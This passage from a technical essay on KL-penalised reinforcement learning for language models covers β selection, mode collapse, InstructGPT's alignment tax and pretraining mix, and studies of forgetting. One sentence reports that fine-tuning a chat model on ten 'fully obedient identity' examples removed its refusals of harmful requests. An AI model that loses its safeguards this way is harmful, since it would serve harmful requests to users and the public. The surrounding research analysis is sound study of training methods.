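Values of β are comparable only when the rewards share a scale. If a correct answer in the 60/40 example earned 10 points instead of 1, β = 0.2 would give A a probability of more than 99.99%. Even with identical rewards, the same β has different effects on different models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and a policy that can take any form, the best policy's log odds of being right equal the reference's log odds plus $1/\beta$. Reaching 90% correct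 therefore requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, but about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it, which seems sensible when the developer can estimate the reference model's accuracy.

### When training amounts to a lower temperature

Developers can also make a model more certain without training it, by lowering the sampling temperature $T$. This means raising the model's probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has exactly this effect when the reward is a multiple $c$ of the reference model's own log probability:

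$$r(y)=c\,\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

If $c$ and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. A 60/40 split in the reference policy becomes 69/31. The change is reversible here, because sampling the new policy at a temperature of 2 restores the 60/40 split.

Human ratings may contain a reward of this kind. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on the loss of variety in fine-tuned models, reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text. If a reward model learns this bias, the best policy will sharpen the reference distribution among responses of equal quality. Even a small bias can matter, because the exponent depends on $c/\beta$. With β = 0.02, a $c$ of 0.02 squares the probabilities.

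Rewards for correct answers can have nearly the same effect. In the 60/40 example, the two average rewards differ by 0.2, about half the reference's log odds of 0.41. The ratio is similar for other calibrated probabilities not too close to 0 or 1, so $c$ is about 0.5, and with β = 0.1 the exponent is about 6. When the likelier answer is right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, the best policy gives it probabilities of 92%, 99.2% and 99.996%. Sampling at a temperature of 6 brings these back to 60%, 69% and 85%. This may help explain why Kadavath's team could repair much of an RLHF model's miscalibration with a single temperature.

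The equivalence applies to whole responses, whereas ordinary software changes the temperature one token at a time, and the results differ, as Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) note in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. Suppose 60% of responses start with X and have one of two equally likely endings, while the other 40% start with Y and all end the same way. The three complete responses then have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Squaring and rescaling these lowers the share of responses that start with X to 53%, whereas squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the first token alone raises it to 69%.

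Mittal and colleagues also tested how much sharpening alone can improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with no KL penalty, using the log probability that the original model gave each response as the reward. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked at 64% but ended at 20%, because the model drifted towards short responses, which tend to have higher probabilities. When they rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy ended at 67%. The higher final accuracy suggests that, at least in this setting, rewarding correct answers does more than lower the temperature.

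### Why the best policy can be narrow

Korbak, Perez and Buckley credited the KL penalty with preserving the variety of the original model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the best policy itself has little variety, so a run that ends in mode collapse may have worked exactly as specified. Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, in which $Z$ cancels:

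$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference gives two responses the same probability and β is small, a small difference in reward makes one far more likely than the other. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common value, a response that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

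If two answers earn equal reward, the best policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities at its original value, whatever β is. Suppose the reference solves a problem by one correct method 30% of the time and by another 2% of the time. The best policy still uses the common method 15 times as often. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change that ratio. This should reassure someone worried about forgetting, because training preserves the original proportions among right answers. It produces a narrow policy only if the reference already strongly favoured one of them.

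When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the best policy favours. In one example, the reference model gives a probability of 1.7% to a response with a reward of 0.75 and 0.26% to a response with a reward of 1. The best policy makes the two equally likely only when β is 0.132. It favours the lower-reward response when β is above that value and the higher-reward response when β is below it.

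One might hope to avoid these problems with a forward KL penalty, which becomes infinite if the policy drops anything the reference would say. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the best policy for that case too:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$, which is larger than any reward, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the original ratios unchanged. In the 60/40 example, this formula gives A 85% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.02, compared with 92% and 99.997% under reverse KL. Forward KL is clearly gentler here, because B's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β and not exponentially. But the policy is still overconfident, and with β = 0.001 it gives A 99.8%.

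In their simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally if the format was right. Under the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. Their formula doesn't fully explain this collapse. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the collapsed runs gave less varied answers than the best policy would.

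Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. Among the sampled responses that score above a threshold, the algorithm picks the one most probable under the reference as an anchor, $z$. Every other response $y$ above the threshold then receives

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

With β = 0.1, the method used 2% of the time in the example above would receive a reward of 1 + 0.1 × ln(15), or 1.27, and the best policy would use both methods equally often. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended questions, a version of MARA with forward KL gave an average of 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 under GRPO, although a measure of variety in meaning did not improve. MARA increases variety by departing from the reference model's proportions, so it doesn't suit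 developers who want to preserve them. It also isn't designed to correct overconfidence on questions with one right answer.

### Can a penalised policy collapse at all?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that seems to contradict GX-Chen's team. It shows that if the reference gives every option some probability, the best penalised policy does too, and concludes that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

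Both results are correct, but they use different standards for collapse. The proof rules out probabilities of exactly zero, while GX-Chen's team ask whether all the good responses have a high probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy keeps at least a fraction $e^{-1/\beta}$ of each response's original probability. This minimum is 37% at β = 1, one part in 22,000 at β = 0.1, and about one part in $10^{434}$ at β = 0.001, where a response at that minimum would never be seen in practice.

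The objective also rewards the model very little for preserving such small probabilities. In the 50/50 example with β = 0.1, the best policy scores only about 0.000005 more than one that drops answer B completely. Random variation between batches of sampled responses would be much larger than this difference.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to reward maximisation itself rather than to the KL penalty, which counteracts it only when carefully tuned. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward.

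### When the model cannot represent the target

The derivation assumed that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a neural network can't represent all of them. Dymetman's main argument is that this limitation can make the policy narrow even when the target is varied.

When rewards are 0 or 1, lowering β towards zero brings the best policy closer to what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong responses removed and its right ones kept in their original proportions. It is the closest distribution to the reference, in reverse KL, that gives only right responses. In theory, a small β therefore gives almost perfect accuracy without any loss of variety among right answers.

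The filtered model can be very hard to represent, because at each token the network would have to compute how likely every possible continuation is to end in a right answer. Memorising one right response and repeating it is much easier. If the network can't represent the filtered model, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is the highest-scoring one it can represent, and for small β the score depends far more on accuracy than on variety. One of Dymetman's examples compares a policy that is right 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model with one that is right 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of its probability. The narrow policy scores higher once β is below about 0.06.

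Dymetman demonstrated the effect on a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so its choice of the third cannot depend directly on the first. The filtered model spreads its probability over nine correct sequences and has an entropy of about 2.0.

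| β | Entropy of the trained policy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

Repeating one symbol is the easiest way for this policy to be correct, so it drops the other six correct sequences, which have about 49% of the filtered model's probability. Other policies of the same type can get much closer to the filtered model, but they are less accurate. The one with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model is correct only 39% of the time, and many developers would reasonably prefer the narrow policy.

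The 60/40 example has the same structure. If the model could tell the questions apart, the best policy would give A on some and B on others. Because it can't, a small β pushes it towards giving A every time, and this single change can be measured as either overconfidence or loss of variety.

A language model sees all the preceding text, so its limitations are less obvious than those of the three-symbol policy. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checks produce filtered models that no standard language model can match, but calls the link to mode collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. In the same toy problem, even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed when training began with a small β. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so how training reaches the final β can matter as well as its value.

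## What did the InstructGPT experiments show about lost capabilities?

To test abilities outside the training prompts, Ouyang and colleagues measured how far InstructGPT's scores fell on several public benchmarks. To reduce the drop, they tried mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning and compared this with strengthening the KL penalty. Mixing in pretraining data worked much better, but it is less clear how much ability the models had actually lost.

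### The objective and its two terms

The team trained two kinds of reinforcement learning model. The first, labelled PPO, maximised reward minus a KL penalty. The second, PPO-ptx, added the pretraining mix, and this is the version the paper usually means by "InstructGPT". One objective covers both:

$$J_{\mathrm{ptx}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

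Here $J(\pi)$ is the penalised objective from earlier, with customers' prompts as the training prompts. The second term averages over passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training data, and it rises when the policy gives those passages a higher probability. PPO and PPO-ptx both used β = 0.02, while the pretraining coefficient γ was 0 for PPO and 27.8 for PPO-ptx. Because β and γ multiply different quantities, the much larger γ does not by itself mean that the second term dominated.

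Each run lasted 256,000 episodes, where an episode is one response to one prompt, and used about 31,000 different prompts. PPO-ptx also trained on eight pretraining examples per episode, about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With four examples per episode, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Using 32 led to better human ratings in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long.

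Reinforcement learning (PPO) started from a GPT-3 model trained for two passes over the human-written example responses, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. This model was also the reference for the KL penalty. The SFT model in the published comparisons is a different one, trained for 16 passes. Its scores show how supervised training alone can affect GPT-3, but they are not PPO's starting scores.

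### Which scores fell

Four of the benchmarks matter most here. SQuADv2 has questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP also has questions about passages, but answering them requires steps such as counting or comparing numbers. In the French–English test, the model translates single sentences. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short text.

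The table gives results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. A "zero-shot" prompt contains no solved examples, and a "few-shot" prompt contains some. F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, and BLEU measures how many word sequences the model's translation shares with a reference translation. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
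|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French–English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot (accuracy) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

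The PPO model was trained with the KL penalty throughout, at the strength that gave the best human ratings. It still scored 21 points below GPT-3 on zero-shot SQuADv2 and 15 points below on French–English translation. The penalty may have prevented larger losses, but it did not preserve these scores.

Mixing pretraining data into PPO (PPO-ptx) recovered most of the lost performance, but not on every test. PPO-ptx matched GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and beat it on HellaSwag, but regained only 2 of the 14 points lost on zero-shot DROP. SFT caused a similar loss on DROP, lowering GPT-3's score from 27.5 to 15.8 without any reinforcement learning or KL penalty. The penalty measured distance from a supervised model, so it did not push the model to reverse a loss that supervised training had already caused.

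Other scores rose. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another increased from 56% for GPT-3 to 70% for PPO. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75% with the standard prompt.

On some tests, the losses also grew with model size. On zero-shot SQuADv2, PPO scored 7 points below GPT-3 at 1.3 billion parameters, 11 below at 6 billion and 21 below at 175 billion. The 175B PPO model even scored slightly lower than the 1.3B one. All three policies trained against the same 6B reward model, so it isn't obvious why the largest lost the most.

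### The "alignment tax"

Ouyang and colleagues called these declines an alignment tax. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) credits the term to the InstructGPT paper and to papers by Askell and colleagues (2021) and Bai and colleagues (2022). The word "tax" reflects the worry, explained in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that developers are less likely to adopt alignment if it makes models worse at tasks people care about.

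The experiments don't show that good behaviour itself causes the losses, although the term "alignment tax" suggests it does. OpenAI's announcement attributes them to aligning the models "only on customer tasks". A narrow reward unrelated to safety could have had the same effect. PPO-ptx avoided most of the losses, and labellers liked its responses about as much as those from PPO alone.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), working outside OpenAI, looked for the alignment tax in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* by testing six OpenAI models on 21 datasets. The models included code-davinci-002, which was trained on text and code; text-davinci-002, which adds supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, which adds PPO. In one test, the models judged whether reviewers liked particular features of a laptop. With three examples in the prompt, accuracy was 97%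 for code-davinci-002, 85% for text-davinci-002 and 86% for text-davinci-003.

The whole decline appeared at the supervised step, and accuracy rose slightly with PPO. Across the full set of tasks, Ye and colleagues found that adding PPO left most results about the same and worsened results on two kinds of task. This evidence is rougher than OpenAI's own because Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples per dataset and couldn't find out which tasks OpenAI had used in supervised fine-tuning. But like the DROP result, it suggests that some of what people attribute to RLHF happens before reinforcement learning begins.

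### A stronger penalty or a pretraining mix?

The most informative experiment is in an appendix of the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3B model with the pretraining coefficient set to zero and a range of KL coefficients up to β = 2.0, a hundred times the default. They measured the KL from the original GPT-3 rather than the supervised model, so the penalty cannot have failed only because it kept the policy close to a model that had already lost some capabilities. Elsewhere they report that the two reference models gave similar results.

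No value of the KL coefficient β fully restored scores on the reading comprehension benchmarks DROP and SQuADv2. Large values also greatly reduced the reward on validation prompts, undoing much of the intended effect of reinforcement learning.

In the matching experiment, the team varied the pretraining coefficient, γ, instead. When γ was 20 or more, the 1.3B model's scores on both tests recovered with only a small loss of reward. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value. The team chose 27.8, which worked at all three model sizes.

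The failure at β = 2.0 is surprising given the formula for the best policy. At that β, if one response earns one more point of reward than another, its likelihood relative to the other is only $e^{1/2}$, or 1.65, times what it was under GPT-3, compared with $e^{50}$ times at β = 0.02. The best policy at β = 2.0 should therefore behave a lot like GPT-3 on customer prompts. Either the run did not get close to the best policy, or it produced a policy that was similar to GPT-3 on customer prompts but still different on DROP and SQuADv2.

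Both explanations are plausible. The policy started from the supervised model, so the penalty had to pull it back towards GPT-3, not just hold it in place. The training software also estimates the penalty from single sampled responses, and a large β multiplies the noise in those estimates. Measuring the KL on the benchmark prompts would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this.

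The experiment also used only the smallest model, which had the smallest losses on SQuADv2, and tracked only two benchmarks. The recovery looks less complete in the final scores of the 1.3B PPO-ptx model. It scored 58.3 on few-shot SQuADv2, almost the same as GPT-3's 58.9, but 45.5 on the zero-shot version, which was below GPT-3's 52.0 and no better than PPO alone.

Longer training weakened the protection as well. When training was twice as long, the 1.3B model with the pretraining mix started above GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2 and ended slightly below it. The mix apparently slowed the decline without stopping it. Because this model started with high scores, its losses seem to have come from reinforcement learning and not from the brief supervised training before it.

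The KL penalty was a poor way to protect benchmark scores, but it was still useful. Even with the pretraining mix in place, people rated responses best when β was small but not zero, which fits the penalty's original purpose of limiting reward-model errors.

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives a more favourable account of the penalty. Alibaba's Qwen team used a KL coefficient of 0.04 and also tried a pretraining term. They found the penalty "adequately robust" against the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, though not on mathematics or code. InstructGPT's penalty had failed on reading comprehension. But the Qwen team tied their finding to one reward model and rescaled its rewards during training, so their 0.04 isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.02. A weaker reward signal may have caused less damage in the first place. Their experience with the pretraining term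 was closer to OpenAI's. It needed much more pretraining data than reinforcement learning data, and too large a coefficient interfered with learning from the reward.

### Why pretraining text protects what the penalty does not

The two terms of the objective constrain the model on different inputs. In OpenAI's breakdown of customer prompts from the reward model data, 46% asked for some kind of written text, 11% asked for brainstorming, and only 2.6% were "closed QA", the category most like SQuADv2 and DROP. More than 96% of the data was in English. The KL penalty therefore rarely compared the policy with the reference model on questions about a passage, and hardly ever on French sentences.

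An update that makes the policy write fuller, friendlier answers to customers can also change how it translates French, but the penalty measures only the change in its answers to customers. Raising β discourages the whole update, including the part customers would like, so reward falls. The effect on French shrinks only to the extent that the policy learns less overall.

The pretraining term, by contrast, penalises updates that lower the probability of text like GPT-3's training data, which includes French, passages with questions and answers, and much else that customers seldom asked for. It leaves the policy fairly free to change its answers to customers. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes mixing in pretraining data as adding the pretraining loss as a regulariser. In that sense, PPO-ptx had two regularisers, each applied to a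 different kind of text.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data distribution was critical, but their experiment can't show whether the data or the objective mattered, because their two remedies differed in both. The KL penalty compares the policy with a reference model, whereas the pretraining term rewards the policy for predicting the actual next word and uses no reference model.

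Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison in *Forgetting in Language Models*, though for supervised fine-tuning and not reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained a model with 205 million parameters on general web text and then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. During fine-tuning they also reused earlier data, which they call "replay", and added either the ordinary next-word loss or a forward KL penalty computed on it. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and the next-word loss was only slightly worse. A KL penalty can therefore protect old abilities well when computed on text that represents them.

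A language model can generate text that resembles its pretraining data, and this text worked about as well as the original data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. They generated replay text by giving the original model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced things like research abstracts and Python code. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting.

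The ordinary next-word loss was more sensitive to the choice of replay data. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so the Llama experiments used another model's, and with this loss forgetting became worse than with no replay at all. A likely reason is that the next-word loss trains the model to imitate the new text, while the KL penalty only discourages changes to its existing predictions. OpenAI avoided the problem by using GPT-3's own data.

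Replay has limits too. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, so that it had little spare capacity. It could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages. A model with spare capacity could learn Spanish and keep its English. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that replay significantly reduced forgetting, measured as the loss on general web text. This measure is broad, but it can miss changes in how a model answers a particular kind of question.

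### Lost ability or a changed way of answering?

A model's F1 score can fall without any loss of comprehension. F1 is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer, and the share of the expected words that appear in the model's answer. A correct answer written as a full sentence loses points for its extra words.

One of the InstructGPT paper's sample prompts shows how this could happen. It contains a news article about the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and asks who announced it. InstructGPT replied, "The Supreme Court announced Ginsburg's death." This is correct, but its F1 would be only 0.57 if the expected answer were "the Supreme Court", under the usual rules, which ignore articles and punctuation. The next question asks what Ginsburg said to her granddaughter. GPT-3 copied the quotation from the article and would get full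 marks. InstructGPT paraphrased it as a plea not to be replaced before the president's term ended, and would get about 0.13.

OpenAI's scoring procedure could add to the effect, since it counted only the text before the first line break in each generated answer.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how large such effects can be by giving text-davinci-003 301 factual questions and comparing automatic scores with human judgement. Without examples in the prompt, only 12.6% of its answers exactly matched an accepted answer, and its F1 was 27.5, but people judged 71.4% of the answers correct. With 64 examples in the prompt, exact matches rose to 33.9%, but the share that people judged correct rose only to 75.8%, so the examples mostly changed the form of the answers.

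Human judgement also raised the scores of ten older systems by 13 to 22 points, because the lists of accepted answers were incomplete. It raised the score of text-davinci-003 without examples by 59 points. These questions came without a passage, so the figures can't be applied to SQuADv2 or DROP, but they show that scoring against such lists can greatly understate a model's accuracy.

The InstructGPT scores give some evidence on the same point. On DROP, the SFT model was 12 points behind GPT-3 without examples, but did as well as GPT-3 in the few-shot setting, where examples show what an answer should look like. The SFT model could evidently still answer these questions, but supervised training had made the ability harder to elicit without examples or had changed the form of the answers.

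Examples in the prompt helped the PPO model less. They halved its gap to GPT-3 on DROP, from 14 points to 7, but narrowed it only slightly on SQuADv2 (from 21 to 18) and translation (from 15 to 13). If answer length were the only problem, a few short sample answers should have helped more. PPO may also have made the model worse at following the pattern of examples in a prompt, which would itself be the loss of a useful ability.

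The team scored multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the given options, so the model didn't have to write anything. On these tests, PPO lost 4 points on zero-shot HellaSwag and gained on sentiment and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The large losses were all on tests where the model had to write its answer. This fits the answer-style explanation quite well, though choosing between options may also be easier for a slightly damaged model than writing an answer.

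Later work shows that a model can keep its knowledge even when its scores collapse almost completely. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this "spurious forgetting" and describe it as a loss of task alignment, the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

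To find out whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts would fail on the second half, since the retraining did not include those answers. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% when they did it at the end of that training.

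Something similar happened with safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

Forgetting isn't always spurious, however. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found both temporary and lasting losses in the same training run. They also used invented biographies, split into two groups with different sets of possible answers. When they trained the model on new people whose answers resembled those of the second group, recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on it, and then declined slowly and permanently.

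They explain the collapse as a shift of all the old facts' internal representations in one common direction, which makes the model favour the new kind of answer. The representations keep their positions relative to one another, so undoing the shift makes the old facts readable again. The lasting loss comes from small changes specific to each fact, which build up over time. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, there was no sudden collapse, only the slow decline.

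These experiments used supervised training on facts, so they show only what could have happened to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues did not report a recovery test like Zheng's. The success of the pretraining mix doesn't show whether the model had been losing knowledge or access to it, because replay can preserve both, and Zheng and colleagues found that replaying some old data restored performance on the old task. The decline in zero-shot DROP performance was probably largely a problem of elicitation, but the declines on SQuADv2 and translation remain unexplained.

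More recent training seems to do less damage, at least on tests that do not depend on answer style. Harmon and colleagues applied their question-by-question measure to nearly 30 models, using multiple-choice tests. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less, the opposite of InstructGPT's pattern on SQuADv2. Harmon and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, and their measure can still count a capability as lost when the test only failed to elicit it.

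Whether InstructGPT lost knowledge or changed its style matters less for judging the penalty. Switching from short answers to full sentences is also a departure from GPT-3's behaviour, and a penalty that kept the policy close to GPT-3 on reading-comprehension questions would have prevented it. A penalty computed on customer prompts did not restore the scores, even at a hundred times its usual strength.

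## Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

InstructGPT's developers tested a penalty for moving away from the original model, and it did little to prevent forgetting. There is better evidence for the idea behind the penalty, that a model forgets less if it stays close to its original version. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues report that a model's KL divergence from its original version, measured only on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. They call this an "empirical forgetting law". But their language models stayed close without any KL penalty, so the law alone does not show that adding one would help.

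### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained some models by SFT and others by reinforcement learning on the same prompts, rewarding success with 1 and failure with 0. The mathematics and chemistry datasets had no worked solutions for SFT to imitate, so the team collected correct ones from the stronger models DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They also trained a robot model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

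The researchers measured forgetting in the language models on six older benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. A higher learning rate tends to increase both learning and forgetting, so comparing one SFT run with one reinforcement learning run could mislead. They therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the highest old-task score that each method reached at a given level of new-task performance.

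Scores on the older benchmarks barely changed as the model improved on the new task with reinforcement learning, but they fell with SFT. The drop was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the older benchmarks. In SFT runs on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started with better general abilities but also lost a good deal of them to reach high accuracy.

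The source of the SFT examples probably affects how much a model forgets. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after SFT on solutions written by Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base. Gemma is from a different model family, so its own outputs were presumably less like the examples. The Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

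### An image task with many right answers

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output an even label if the digit is even and an odd label if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The team first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

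Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the network gives each even label 19% and each odd label 1% for a picture of a 4. Fine-tuning can make it perfectly accurate in several ways:

| What the network learns to answer for even digits | Accuracy | Reverse KL from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100% | 1.66 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 100% | 0.97 |
| All five even labels, equally often | 100% | 0.05 |

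The team used the first two rows as SFT labels, with matching rules for odd digits. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded any correct label. When the team plotted forgetting against forward KL from the original network, all the methods fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. The team attributed the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

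The third row of the table is an example of what they call the oracle, the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original model. This is the same as Dymetman's filtered model, the original with its wrong answers removed. SFT on labels drawn from the oracle forgot less than reinforcement learning did. This is the paper's best evidence that distance predicts forgetting, because the team chose the distance in advance instead of only observing it. It also shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for low forgetting. In a further test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model on both tasks.

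Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well in the image task:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, counting weights important to the old task more heavily | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
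| Weight change, summed over all weights | 0.34 |

The poor results for weight changes count against the common explanation that SFT causes forgetting because it changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) proposes this explanation, but Shenfeld and colleagues found large weight changes without forgetting, and forgetting with small ones. They also examined a report that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights. In their runs, this happened because the number format used for training rounded away very small updates. With a more precise format, the effect disappeared and the models performed the same.

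### Why learning from one's own samples finds nearby solutions

Suppose again that a model solves a problem by one correct method 30% of the time and by another 2% of the time, and is almost always wrong otherwise. An expert uses a third correct method, which the model would produce only once in 10,000 attempts.

In reinforcement learning, the model might generate 100 responses. About 30 use the common method, about two use the rarer one, and the expert's method almost certainly doesn't appear. The algorithm raises the probability of the correct responses it sampled, and the next batch comes from the slightly changed model. Probability therefore moves mostly between methods the model already used. SFT on the expert's solutions raises the probability of the expert's method from the first step, however unlikely the model was to use it.

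Both kinds of training can reach perfect accuracy, but at different distances from the original model. A policy that uses only the model's two original methods, in their original proportions, has a reverse KL of −ln(0.32), or 1.14 nats. One that always uses the expert's method has a reverse KL of ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats.

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in learning from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two factors on the chemistry task. A simpler algorithm that trains only on the model's own correct responses behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from other models' correct and incorrect responses, behaved like SFT. The difference between reinforcement learning and SFT therefore came from whose responses the model learned from, not from whether wrong ones were included.

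They also offer a theorem. With rewards of 0 or 1, and under certain conditions, policy gradient training (the family of methods that includes GRPO) converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\,\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always right, and $\Pi$ is the set the model can represent. The proof treats training as two alternating steps. One removes the wrong responses from the current policy, and the other finds the representable policy closest to the result. The proof requires $\Pi$ to have a particular mathematical form (an exponential family) and to include a perfect policy. It also requires the second step to be exact, or to have errors that add up to a finite total.

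Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't have the required form. The condition on the second step is also hard to meet, because ordinary training takes only one small step towards the filtered policy before drawing new samples. This matters even for a simple policy that stores a separate score for each response. On average, a policy gradient step raises the score of each correct response in proportion to its current probability. The common method in the example gets 15 times the increase of the rarer one, so the ratio between their probabilities grows, whereas the theorem's solution would preserve it. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why reinforcement learning avoids distant solutions than for predicting exactly where it stops.

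### From the law to a penalty

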